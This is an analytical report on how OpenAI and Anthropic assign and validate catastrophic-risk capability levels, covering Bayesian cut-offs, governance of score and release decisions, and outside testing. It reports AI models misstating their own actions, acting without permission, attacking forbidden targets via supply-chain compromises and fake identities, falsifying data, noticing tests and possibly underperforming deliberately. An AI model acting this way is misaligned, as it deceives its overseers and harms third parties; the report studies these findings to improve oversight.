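The company with the practice network could reason as follows, using numbers invented for illustration. It considers a missed danger four times as bad as a false alarm, so its cut-off is 20%.

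| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the model has passed | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | – | 1 to 9 | 10% | Leave the score alone |
| The model breaks into the network | 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% | Raise it provisionally |
| It succeeds in a second, independent test | 4 | 24 to 9 | 73% | Keep it raised |
| It does poorly in a third test | 1/3 | 8 to 9 | 47% | Keep it raised |

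The break-in alone justifies raising the score, even though the chance that the model has reached the threshold is then only 40%. The company should act on the higher level but say only that it cannot rule that level out. Even at 73%, the company might want another test before announcing that the model has reached it.

### Why lowering a score can take more evidence

The company uses the same 20% cut-off to raise and lower the score, but it will often need more evidence to lower it than it needed to raise it. The probability began at 10%, so any result with a likelihood ratio above 2.25 would have raised it above the cut-off. After two alarming tests it is 73%, and getting it back below 20% would take reassuring evidence with a combined ratio of about 1/11. One poor performance with a ratio of 1/3 would not be enough. A second, equally reassuring result would lower the probability to 23%,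 and a third would lower it to 9%.

The difference comes from how much evidence the company has already collected. A score that rests on one result should be fairly easy to reverse. If the company had run only the first test, the same poor performance would have lowered the probability from 40% to 18%, and the company could have withdrawn the provisional score.

Another reason is that a failed test is usually weaker evidence than a passed one. Suppose 60% of models above the threshold would pass a test, and 10% of models below it would. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is above the threshold by six (60% divided by 10%), while a failure multiplies them by about 0.44 (40% divided by 90%). If a model passes one such test and fails another, a developer that began with a 10% probability that the model is above the threshold ends at 23% and should keep the score raised.

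A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. A capable model can also fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it refused or did badly on purpose. A success is stronger evidence of capability because fewer other things can explain it, though contamination and badly defended targets can.

#### What the rule assumes

The calculation assumes the tests are independent. Two tests on the same practice network would share its defects, so a second success would add much less evidence than a ratio of 4 suggests. OpenAI's new set of flaws was valuable partly because it did not have the public benchmark's contamination problem.

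It also assumes that the company counts all of its results. Developers test many versions of a model in many ways. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of setting off each of ten independent tests, there is a 65% chance that at least one will raise an alarm. The company will greatly overestimate the danger if it looks only at the alarming result, and it will mislead everyone else if it publishes only the reassuring ones.

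The likelihood ratios are guesses. Nobody has a large collection of models known to be above or below the Critical threshold, so nobody can measure how often each group passes a test. The developer has to estimate the ratio from expert opinion and from weaker models, so a small difference such as 18% against 20% should not decide anything.

A developer bears most of c, because it pays for the delay and the extra computing, while the public would bear most of L. Suppose L is four times as large as c, but the developer counts only a quarter of L. The two mistakes then look equally bad to the developer, so it will wait until the probability reaches 50% instead of 20%. It could do this while reporting its test results honestly. Writing a low cut-off into the safety framework in advance would limit the problem.

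A developer has more than two options. It can isolate the model and run another test before it says anything, which is sensible if the delay is only a few days and nobody is using the model. It can also tighten its safeguards at once and make the determination later, as OpenAI did with Astra. Publishing a provisional score would tell the public that it has taken this second course.

### A null result in biology

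The hardest practical test of when a finding should lower a risk score comes from biology. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use the internet but not the models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

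OpenAI and Anthropic had both adopted biological precautions in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. The trial addressed this question, but very few participants succeeded: four of 77 in the AI group and five of 76 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about ten percentage points worse with AI to about seven points better, so the trial could not rule out that AI doubled the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group.

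The result is still evidence, because it is roughly four times as likely if the models made no difference as if they doubled the success rate, assuming nothing else is known about how often novices succeed without AI. A developer that had put the chance of a doubling at 50% should have lowered that to about 20%.

With the costs in the earlier example, that is right at the cut-off. For biological weapons, L is probably much more than four times c. If it were 19 times c, the cut-off would be 5%, and the trial alone would be too weak to lower a score, even for the kind of model the novices used.

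The case is weaker still for newer models, because the trial did not test them. Astra scored 55.78% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology that OpenAI gives it, while an expert at the 80th percentile scores about 31%. A model with better knowledge might help novices where the mid-2025 models did not, so no developer should lower a current model's level based on this trial.

The trial should, however, change how developers interpret their written tests. Models from 2025 already did well on questions about laboratory work, yet novices who used them did not complete the tasks more often. A high score on such questions is therefore weaker evidence of real danger than it seemed, for Astra as much as for older models. When developers apply the rule, they should use a likelihood ratio closer to 1 for written tests.

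OpenAI seems to accept that laboratory evidence could override the written tests. Astra exceeded the company's marks on three of four tests for High biological capability, and OpenAI concluded that it should be "precautionarily treated as High", but added that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people might change this conclusion. OpenAI also suspects that two of those three tests are saturated, meaning that they are now too easy to distinguish between new models. If models pass a test whether or not they are dangerous, another pass provides almost no evidence of danger. A larger trial with a current model would be far more informative than further written questions, and a clear null result from it could justify lowering the score.

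### The case against easy provisional scores

A low cut-off produces many false alarms. If developers announced ten provisional scores, each with a 40% chance of being right, about six would be wrong even if every developer had followed the rule. Governments and security teams might then stop responding to these announcements, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

In the worked example, the company assumed that raising the score prevents the whole loss L. If people respond only half as well to warnings as they once did, raising the score prevents only half of L, and the cut-off rises from 20% to 33%. Frequent warnings weaken that response and make each new warning less useful, so a developer deciding whether to raise one model's score also has to consider the effect on later warnings.

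Alarm fatigue is a stronger objection to announcing weak findings than to acting on them inside the company. OpenAI could isolate Astra and monitor its reasoning even if the public had grown tired of warnings about dangerous models. The objection also depends on how earlier warnings turned out, and OpenAI's first provisional Critical score was later confirmed.

Critics can also object that a frightening score is good advertising. A company that says its model may be too dangerous to release is also saying that the model is very capable. OpenAI's documents show how similar the two messages can be. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI lists the 100% on ExploitBench among the model's achievements, next to its results in mathematics. In the system card, the company warns that contamination may have inflated the same score.

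A provisional score should require the developer to give something up, which is the best answer to the suspicion that it announced a finding only for publicity. OpenAI paused work on Astra and delayed its release, which would be a lot to give up for attention. A developer that announced a possible Critical level and changed nothing in its research or security would deserve much less trust. Such sacrifices make publicity less likely to be the only motive, but they do not prove that the finding is sound.

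The best-supported objection is that provisional levels rarely come down. In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology as a precaution. In September 2026, it was still describing the same rating for Astra as precautionary. In November, it rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, as Critical, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber had been High.

Some of this is expected, because newer models are more capable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also notes that OpenAI can reassess a model when new data appears, so the framework doesn't require a level to stay up. But a developer has little incentive to lower one. If it does and the model later causes harm, the developer will clearly be blamed, whereas the burden of an unnecessary level is spread among users whose requests the model refuses and defenders who cannot get access. Good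 studies also take time. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and developers had moved on to newer ones by the time the results could inform a decision.

A developer can reduce this problem by publishing, along with a provisional score, the date it will review the score and the results that would lead it to confirm or withdraw it. For Astra, OpenAI could have said on 7 August that it would look for successful attacks on hardened products without human guidance, and that it would withdraw the provisional score if several well-equipped attempts failed. Readers could then have judged the September designation against a standard OpenAI set before it knew the results.

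## Who approves a score and who approves a release

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after it designated the model as Critical. The designation was a finding about what the model can do, while the release was a separate decision about who may use it and on what conditions.

The two are connected, because a higher level requires stronger safeguards. But a level only sets the conditions for a release. Someone still has to judge whether the company has met them, and a company may hold a model back for reasons that have nothing to do with its level. OpenAI's models from 2026 include all four combinations:

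| | The company releases the model | The company holds the model back |
|---|---|---|
| The level rises | GPT-6 Astra in September: Critical in cybersecurity, with stronger safeguards | Astra in August: possibly Critical, still in development |
| The company announces no change of level | GPT-5.6 Sol: High in cybersecurity, like GPT-5.3-Codex before it | GPT-6.1 Astra in September: shelved because of its behaviour |

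Astra appears twice because its position changed within a month. OpenAI held the model back in August, when the evidence of danger was still preliminary. By September the evidence was much stronger, but OpenAI released the model because it had stronger protections.

A rival's actions can also affect a release without changing the model's level. The 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The OpenAI model would be as capable as before, so its level should stay the same.

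### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users.

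The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that in tests the model misstated its own actions more often than the previous version did, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). The model sometimes began a task without asking the user's permission, and it tried to reach outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe. OpenAI's capability levels do not measure these failures of behaviour.

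OpenAI does not seem to have published a system card or a formal level for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The website that hosts the addendum is for the cards of deployed systems, and GPT-6.1 Astra was never deployed.

The missing score would matter less if OpenAI had abandoned the model, but InfoCity reported that the company intends to train the model's base further and build new GPT-6 models from it. Without a score, outsiders have to infer that GPT-6.1 Astra is probably Critical in cybersecurity, because its predecessor already was and it was reportedly better at long tasks.

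"For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Weighing trade-offs is a reasonable way to decide on a release, since a company has to consider both a model's usefulness and its faults, but it is a poor way to set a risk score. The consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence a company requires before it raises a score, but a model's ability to break into a hardened system does not depend on the consequences of a delay.

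### How OpenAI changes a score

Suppose OpenAI's testers had watched a model break into the practice network in early 2024, when the first Preparedness Framework was in force. The Preparedness team ran the evaluations and maintained the Scorecard, so it would have prepared the case for a higher score and sent it to the Safety Advisory Group, which assessed the merits.

The group's chair would have forwarded the case to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive had designated. The chair had to include reasons and a draft of possible next steps, such as approving a change to the Scorecard, and share the case with the board and the Preparedness team. Leadership would then have decided, and the board could have reversed that decision or ordered a different course.

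The Preparedness team normally reported once a month. If a severe risk developed quickly, it could ask the advisory group to process its report urgently, and the group's chair would coordinate an immediate response with leadership. A break-in by a model that staff were already using might have justified such a request.

OpenAI's procedure involved many people but left most of the power with leadership, which only the board could overrule. Leadership could decide without the advisory group, so the group could not "filibuster". Leadership also appointed the group's members and chair, in consultation with the board, and the chair made the final decision within the group.

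#### What the 2025 framework kept

The 2025 framework kept leadership's final say, the board's power to reverse decisions and the fast track, and repeated that the advisory group cannot filibuster. But it described the division of work differently. The advisory group now reads the Capabilities Report and either determines whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper investigation. Leadership decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the residual risk.

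This nearly gives the two decisions to different people, but the framework also makes leadership responsible for "all final decisions", which would include the risk level if leadership disagreed with the group. OpenAI set no special procedure for such a disagreement, so leadership could overrule the group on a risk level as easily as on a release.

The 2025 text drops some of the earlier checks. It no longer requires a monthly report or a copy of each case for the board, and it removes the board's role in appointing the advisory group. Instead, the board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but it has to know that there is something to ask about.

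The committee does have authority over releases. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the committee would become an independent board oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. That power applies to the release, and if the committee had accepted too low a risk level, it might see no reason to use it.

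#### The Preparedness team

The 2025 framework also left the Preparedness team out of its list of roles. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Constantin pointed out that this matches the arrangement the Financial Times described. OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that different people are responsible for different risks, but disagree about whether a team still exists. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI replied.

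Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the reorganisation, and CTech reported that the company saw it as integrating safety more deeply into development. That view was harder to accept because the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the previous head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, among several recent departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams.

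Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI could disband the team without changing them. Under the 2023 rules, it would have had to rewrite its procedure, because the team maintained the Scorecard, prepared the cases and could ask for the fast track.

Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. This could affect a score when evidence from one area bears on another. For example, if the cybersecurity researchers find that a model can deliberately underperform in tests, the biologists need to know before they trust a low result. All three leaders report to Jain, which partly answers the objection. It also brings the score and release decisions closer together, because Jain manages the people who assess capabilities and is also the executive who explained why GPT-6.1 Astra was not fit for release.

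#### Reviews before each stage

In its post of 18 November 2026 on managing frontier risk, OpenAI said a model must pass a safety review before it advances to each stage of its lifecycle. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and the board's committee oversees them. So a model needs approval before employees use it for practical work, and again before the public uses it.

The main improvement is the review before internal use. The 2025 framework already covered some models in development, but its ordinary procedure led up to a deployment. With the earlier review, someone has to consider the practice-network result before the company's own engineers start working with the model. The advisory group's role is weaker than it could be, though, because the group "may" take part but apparently does not have to.

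OpenAI had proposed a similar check on training in September. It wanted structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, could continue. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that making safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

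The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the September guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment. OpenAI recommended that developers attack their own sandboxes with copies of the model in training, store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them, and install a monitor that alerts a person on call and pauses the run automatically.

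The power to stop a model is thus spreading further down the company than the power to release one. Since August, OpenAI has expected its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). They do not have to wait for the chief executive. The difference is sensible because the company can restart a training run the next day but cannot easily undo a release.

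A safety case applies to a particular setting, so it is part of the decision to proceed, not of the risk level. But it relies on that level, and it is much easier to argue that a High model is safe to release than that a Critical one is. Anyone who needs the argument to succeed therefore has a reason to prefer the lower level.

### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees how the company carries out the policy, to approve an assessment. Staff with the relevant expertise draft it, and colleagues criticise it before the two executives decide. Anthropic then notifies its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors.

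Under the version of the policy in force in 2025, the two executives determined whether a model had crossed a threshold and decided any questions about deployment. Before going ahead with a deployment, they had to send the board and the Trust their decision, the report behind it and any feedback, but they did not need approval from either body. A change to the policy itself, such as a new threshold, required the board's approval and consultation with the Trust.

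Anthropic, like OpenAI, had the same people approve both the score and the release, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both had to agree. The officer could therefore block an assessment if the chief executive wanted to keep a score down. OpenAI's advisory group has no such veto. This protection depends on the officer's independence. An officer who could lose the job by refusing to sign, or who had spent months preparing the launch, would add little scrutiny.

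The rule on policy changes addresses a different risk, that an executive who cannot dispute a test result might redefine the threshold instead. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the board would have had to approve that change. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework and leadership decides on them in the usual way, so the board would have to step in to stop one.

### The case for a single decision-maker

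If the chief executive approves both the risk score and the release, the board knows whom to hold responsible after a disaster. If one executive sets the score and another approves the release, the first can say that the safeguards should have been better, and the second can say that the score was too low.

The two decisions also draw on the same knowledge. To interpret Astra's biology scores, for example, someone has to allow for the model's refusals, and the people who built the refusals understand them best. At the Critical level, the decisions are even harder to separate because the company needs new safeguards as soon as it raises the level. OpenAI might have taken longer to restrict Astra in August if two offices had needed to agree.

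A separate rating officer would have biases too. In the worked example, the cut-off for raising a score was 20%. An officer who gets blamed for every missed danger but hardly notices the harm from delays might count only a quarter of the harm from a false alarm. The cut-off would then fall to about 6%, and the officer would issue many more provisional scores that turned out to be wrong.

OpenAI gave up the flagship launch of GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its developer conference, which is some evidence that a company with a single chain of command can refuse a release. But it did so because of the model's behaviour, in a month when its own incidents were in the news. The case is little evidence of whether the company would raise a borderline risk level without public attention.

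### The case against

The executive who approves a release usually wants it to happen, and the risk score can delay or block it. If a model scores just over a threshold instead of just under it, the existing safeguards may no longer be enough, and the release may have to wait for weeks of new work.

OpenAI's chief executive had strong financial reasons to keep to a release date. The company's annualised revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, and much of the growth followed the release of GPT-5.6 five weeks earlier, according to Financial Times sources cited by ETV Bharat. Anthropic was growing faster, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

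The pressure can lower a score even if nobody changes a result, because testers with less time usually discover less of what a model can do. Astra needed more than a day to produce its first working attack on a browser. If OpenAI had stopped the test after 24 hours, the testers would have accurately recorded a failure. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Faster automated tests may explain part of the cut, but they don't replace long attempts by experts.

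In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that its culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The state cites 80 incidents that it says show a loss of control, including the Hugging Face break-in. The allegations concern how OpenAI ran its models more than how it scored them. There seems to be no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has ever lowered a risk level to meet a launch date. Outsiders probably wouldn't see such evidence if it existed, because drafts and disagreements stay inside the company.

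The case against giving the person who wants the launch the last word on the risk level is stronger overall. Shared knowledge is a good reason for the people who assess capabilities and the people who build safeguards to work together, but it does not justify that arrangement. People also remain accountable when the two approvals are separate, as long as the company records who decided what.

### Ways to protect the level

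#### A separate rating officer

A company could let an officer set the risk level. The board's safety committee would appoint that officer, and only the committee could dismiss them. The chief executive would still decide on the release, but would have to accept the officer's level or appeal to the committee. At OpenAI, this officer could be the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, if leadership no longer controlled who held that job.

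The officer would need a budget and control over how long the tests run. Otherwise the company could let the officer interpret the results freely but give the testers only a day to produce them. To limit the opposite bias, the committee could set the cut-off for provisional scores in advance and review how many of them the company later withdrew. This arrangement is the most thorough internal remedy, although the officer would still work for a company that profits from releases.

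#### Recorded dissent

Recording disagreement would take almost no effort. In 2023 OpenAI required anyone who proposed a change to the framework to summarise the evidence for and against the change. The 2025 text requires the company to document the advisory group's decision and reasoning. Neither version requires a record of dissenting members' views.

A rule could require any member who thinks the level is too low to write a page explaining why, which would go to the board's committee before the release. The committee would then know when to use its powers. Members might still keep quiet, because leadership appoints them for one-year terms and can decline to reappoint them. Longer terms, or appointment by the board, would make the rule more useful.

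#### Staff reporting channels

The people who run the tests may know that a risk level is wrong before any committee does. At OpenAI, any employee can report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how the company is applying it, and the company has committed to investigate. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. In 2023, OpenAI planned to let employees see the reports and decisions themselves, with redactions, so they now have less information for checking whether a level is right.

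Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Because the officer also approves the levels, the company committed to letting complaints about the officer's conduct go to the board. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic danger and to give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

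These channels work best when someone has broken a rule, but a wrong level is often a matter of judgement. A tester who thinks two successful attacks are enough for Critical, when the advisory group wanted five, has no violation to report. OpenAI's wording is broad enough to cover such a concern, but the company could explicitly promise that a disagreement about a level will reach the board's committee.

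It is also hard for staff concerns to reach the public. Apollo Research, one of the outside groups that began assessing OpenAI's models in November, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI refused to attest, which would at least alert readers to a gap.

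#### A level before a launch date

A company could also forbid its staff to set a launch date until it has settled the risk score. The advisory group would record the score, the evidence and the version of the model it had tested. Product teams would start planning only after that, so a planned launch date could not influence the score.

The level could not be completely final, because models change between testing and release. The company would have to repeat its main tests on the final version and raise the level if they showed a gain. It could lower the level only by repeating the whole procedure with new evidence. Staff would also guess at likely dates, especially before a conference, so the rule would reduce the pressure without removing it.

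OpenAI announced Astra's level only two days before it began the release, and outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the release date before it decided the level. The order probably did no harm in this case, because OpenAI assigned its highest level, but it could matter a great deal for a model near the threshold. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating in the system card when it decided the level and when it set the launch date.

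## What independent validation can confirm

Even with a separate rating officer, recorded dissent and published dates, readers would still be relying on the company's word. Independent validation is a check of a developer's evidence or conclusion by a party the developer does not control. What it can confirm depends on what that party sees and is free to test.

### Four kinds of check

Suppose the company with the practice network asks outsiders to check its new cybersecurity score. They could read the company's written argument or review its method, including how it built the network and counted successes. They could also rerun the company's tests on the same model, or design their own tests with access to internal records, staff and a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

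| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the argument | A conclusion that does not follow from the evidence, or a misread threshold | Results that are wrong, or that the company left out |
| Reviewing the method | A badly defended network, too little time for the model, unfair scoring | Mistakes in running the test or recording its result |
| Rerunning the tests | Recording mistakes, lucky or unlucky runs, invented results | Faults in the test itself, which the rerun repeats |
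| Designing new tests with inside access | Badly chosen tests, and abilities the company did not look for | Dangers outside the agreed scope, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test |

A rerun can be less informative than a review of the method, even though it sounds more rigorous. If the practice network lacked ordinary defences, the outsiders would break into it as easily as the company did. They would confirm the result without learning anything about whether the model can attack a hardened target.

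In the earlier example, a second, independent test raised the probability that the model had passed the threshold from 40% to 73%. A rerun on the same network might have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which would raise the probability from 40% to 44%.

New tests by outsiders are the strongest check, but only if the testers get the right version of the model. OpenAI reported that SecureBio tested pre-release versions of Astra, including one that almost never refuses. Testers with only the public product would have had to account for its many refusals.

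### The audits OpenAI promised in 2023

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit the Scorecard evaluations and related safeguards. The auditors would reproduce the findings or review the methodology. The Safety Advisory Group would decide how often audits took place, and the company's leadership or board could also request one.

From the start, the promise set no minimum frequency for audits. Decisions about audits also followed the usual procedure, in which leadership made the final decision unless the board overruled it. The company could therefore technically keep the promise while auditing very little.

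No audit of the Scorecard seems to have become public, and OpenAI never published the regularly updated Scorecard that the auditors were meant to check. The 2025 framework replaced the promise of audits with a promise to work with outside evaluators if OpenAI judged that a release warranted deeper testing and if such testing was available and feasible.

Outsiders nonetheless tested Astra before its release, and in one respect they went further than the 2023 promise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), SecureBio, Apollo Research and Irregular all ran their own tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes giving the model security goals against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting a flaw or preparing a route to the target. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any at the highest level,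 which Irregular calls Elite.

But each group studied one part of the evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have had the job of auditing the score, which would have meant checking whether all the results together, including those OpenAI did not publish, supported the level.

### When Anthropic must accept a review

Anthropic requires a full external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted".

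A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research described earlier. A report is significantly redacted if the cuts leave readers of the public version unable to meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted.

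Once both conditions are met, Anthropic sends the report to at least one reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, covering the strength of the reasoning, any disagreement with the main claims, ways to reduce the risk, and whether the redactions are reasonable.

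The reviewer may publish criticism of the report and of Anthropic's conduct during the review, but not confidential information. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before the 30 days begin. Anthropic hopes the review will eventually be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

Anthropic requires reviewers to have experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities and the ways these can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams whose success depends entirely on work for it and similar companies. The Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer since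 April 2026 (version 3.2, according to Anthropic's version history).

These rules are good, but the review they govern may never take place. The main risk with an official score is that a developer wrongly concludes that its model is below a threshold. If Anthropic made this mistake, the model would not count as "highly capable" under its policy, so no outside review would be required.

The Trust can close this gap because since April it has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, whatever the model's level, but Anthropic may choose to hold such a review in private. About once a year, the company also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that the two required executives signed an assessment, but would not check whether their conclusions were correct.

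In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the GovAI research blog, Williams and Freund argue that because the conditions for review are narrow, Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework". They view the policy more favourably overall, mainly because Risk Reports disclose more than other companies do. Anthropic says it is treating this kind of review as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. Williams and Freund reply that committing to work with reviewers would encourage people to set up such organisations.

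#### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports even though the policy did not require it. In 2025, it examined a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its developer's work. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the report's argument.

METR was more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report and thought Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

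METR had not shown that Claude had crossed the threshold. Reviewers who find a weak argument show that the evidence does not establish the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. To determine whether Claude had crossed the threshold, METR would have needed the measurements that Anthropic's staff survey stood in for, such as how quickly Anthropic's models had improved and how much of that improvement was due to AI.

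The review does not seem to have changed the score. In September Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic's policy does not require it to answer a reviewer's objections, or to treat a conclusion as provisional until it does. Such reviews would be more useful if developers had to respond when a qualified reviewer finds that the evidence does not support a "below threshold" conclusion. The developer would have to either supply better evidence by a fixed date or say that it cannot rule the level out.

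### AISI's tests of Astra

#### Confirmation of the Critical level

The best outside evidence for Astra's score came three months after OpenAI assigned it. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

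The models started on a machine with access to the network but no login details for its systems. AISI gave them the single goal of obtaining the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research division's chief administrator, and had not planted a route to it. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

Astra's result in the outside test is close to OpenAI's Critical condition, which is carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Sol failed the same test, and OpenAI had scored Sol below Critical, so the test supports both scores. If Sol had also passed, the test would have cast doubt on one of them.

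AISI reported several limits. It had switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring capability. But no security staff were watching the network, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was also smaller than most real organisations' networks and, unlike them, had no cloud services. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

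The test also had a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their connections as internal and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI could correct the router and rerun the test, much as OpenAI did after its testers' mistake with the browser. Until then, the result is strong evidence that Astra can improvise attacks, but weaker evidence that it can get through every layer of a hardened network.

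#### Two figures for the same behaviour

AISI had studied a different question before the release: whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to touch. In simulations, AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity task that earlier attempts had failed to solve, with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses, so Astra could not reach any real system.

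In the system card of 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra showed the unwanted behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. For example, it wrote malicious code for open-source projects and created fake identities to deceive their developers. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, the count fell to 2 of 500 runs.

On 28 September, AISI published its own account, which said that Astra had completed a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that the target relies on) in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

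| | System card, 3 September | AISI's account, 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for Astra | 12.0% (60 of 499 runs) | 29.2% |
| Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 6.3% |
| Rate for GPT-5.5 | Not given | 0% |
| After AISI clarified the scope | 0.4% (2 of 500 runs) | Occasional complete attacks |

The two rates for Astra probably don't measure the same thing. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card. Completed attacks are also a stricter standard than malicious activity in general, so counting only those should have given a lower rate if the simulations had stayed the same. The rate was higher, which suggests that AISI had changed the simulations in the meantime.

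The comparison with Sol mattered more than the higher rate did. OpenAI had introduced Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. A reader on 3 September could see that Astra sometimes attacked forbidden targets, but could not see that Sol had done so less than a quarter as often.

OpenAI's evidence for its claim came from replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and looking for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Its monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. This finding and AISI's can both be true, because AISI tested Astra under unusual pressure, on a hacking task that seemed impossible to solve honestly, which is very different from ordinary coding. AISI's test was also closer to the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in.

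The models may also have noticed that they were in a simulation. Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. Astra asked for permission in 81% of cases, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. But Astra sometimes went ahead after an automated reply, even when its reasoning showed it had recognised the reply as automated.

Apollo Research faced the same problem when it tested Astra for deception. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning Astra was allowed, its reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo also had only three days for testing. It concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

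These results on behaviour bear on Astra's safeguards, not on its official score.

### How a scoring choice can decide the result

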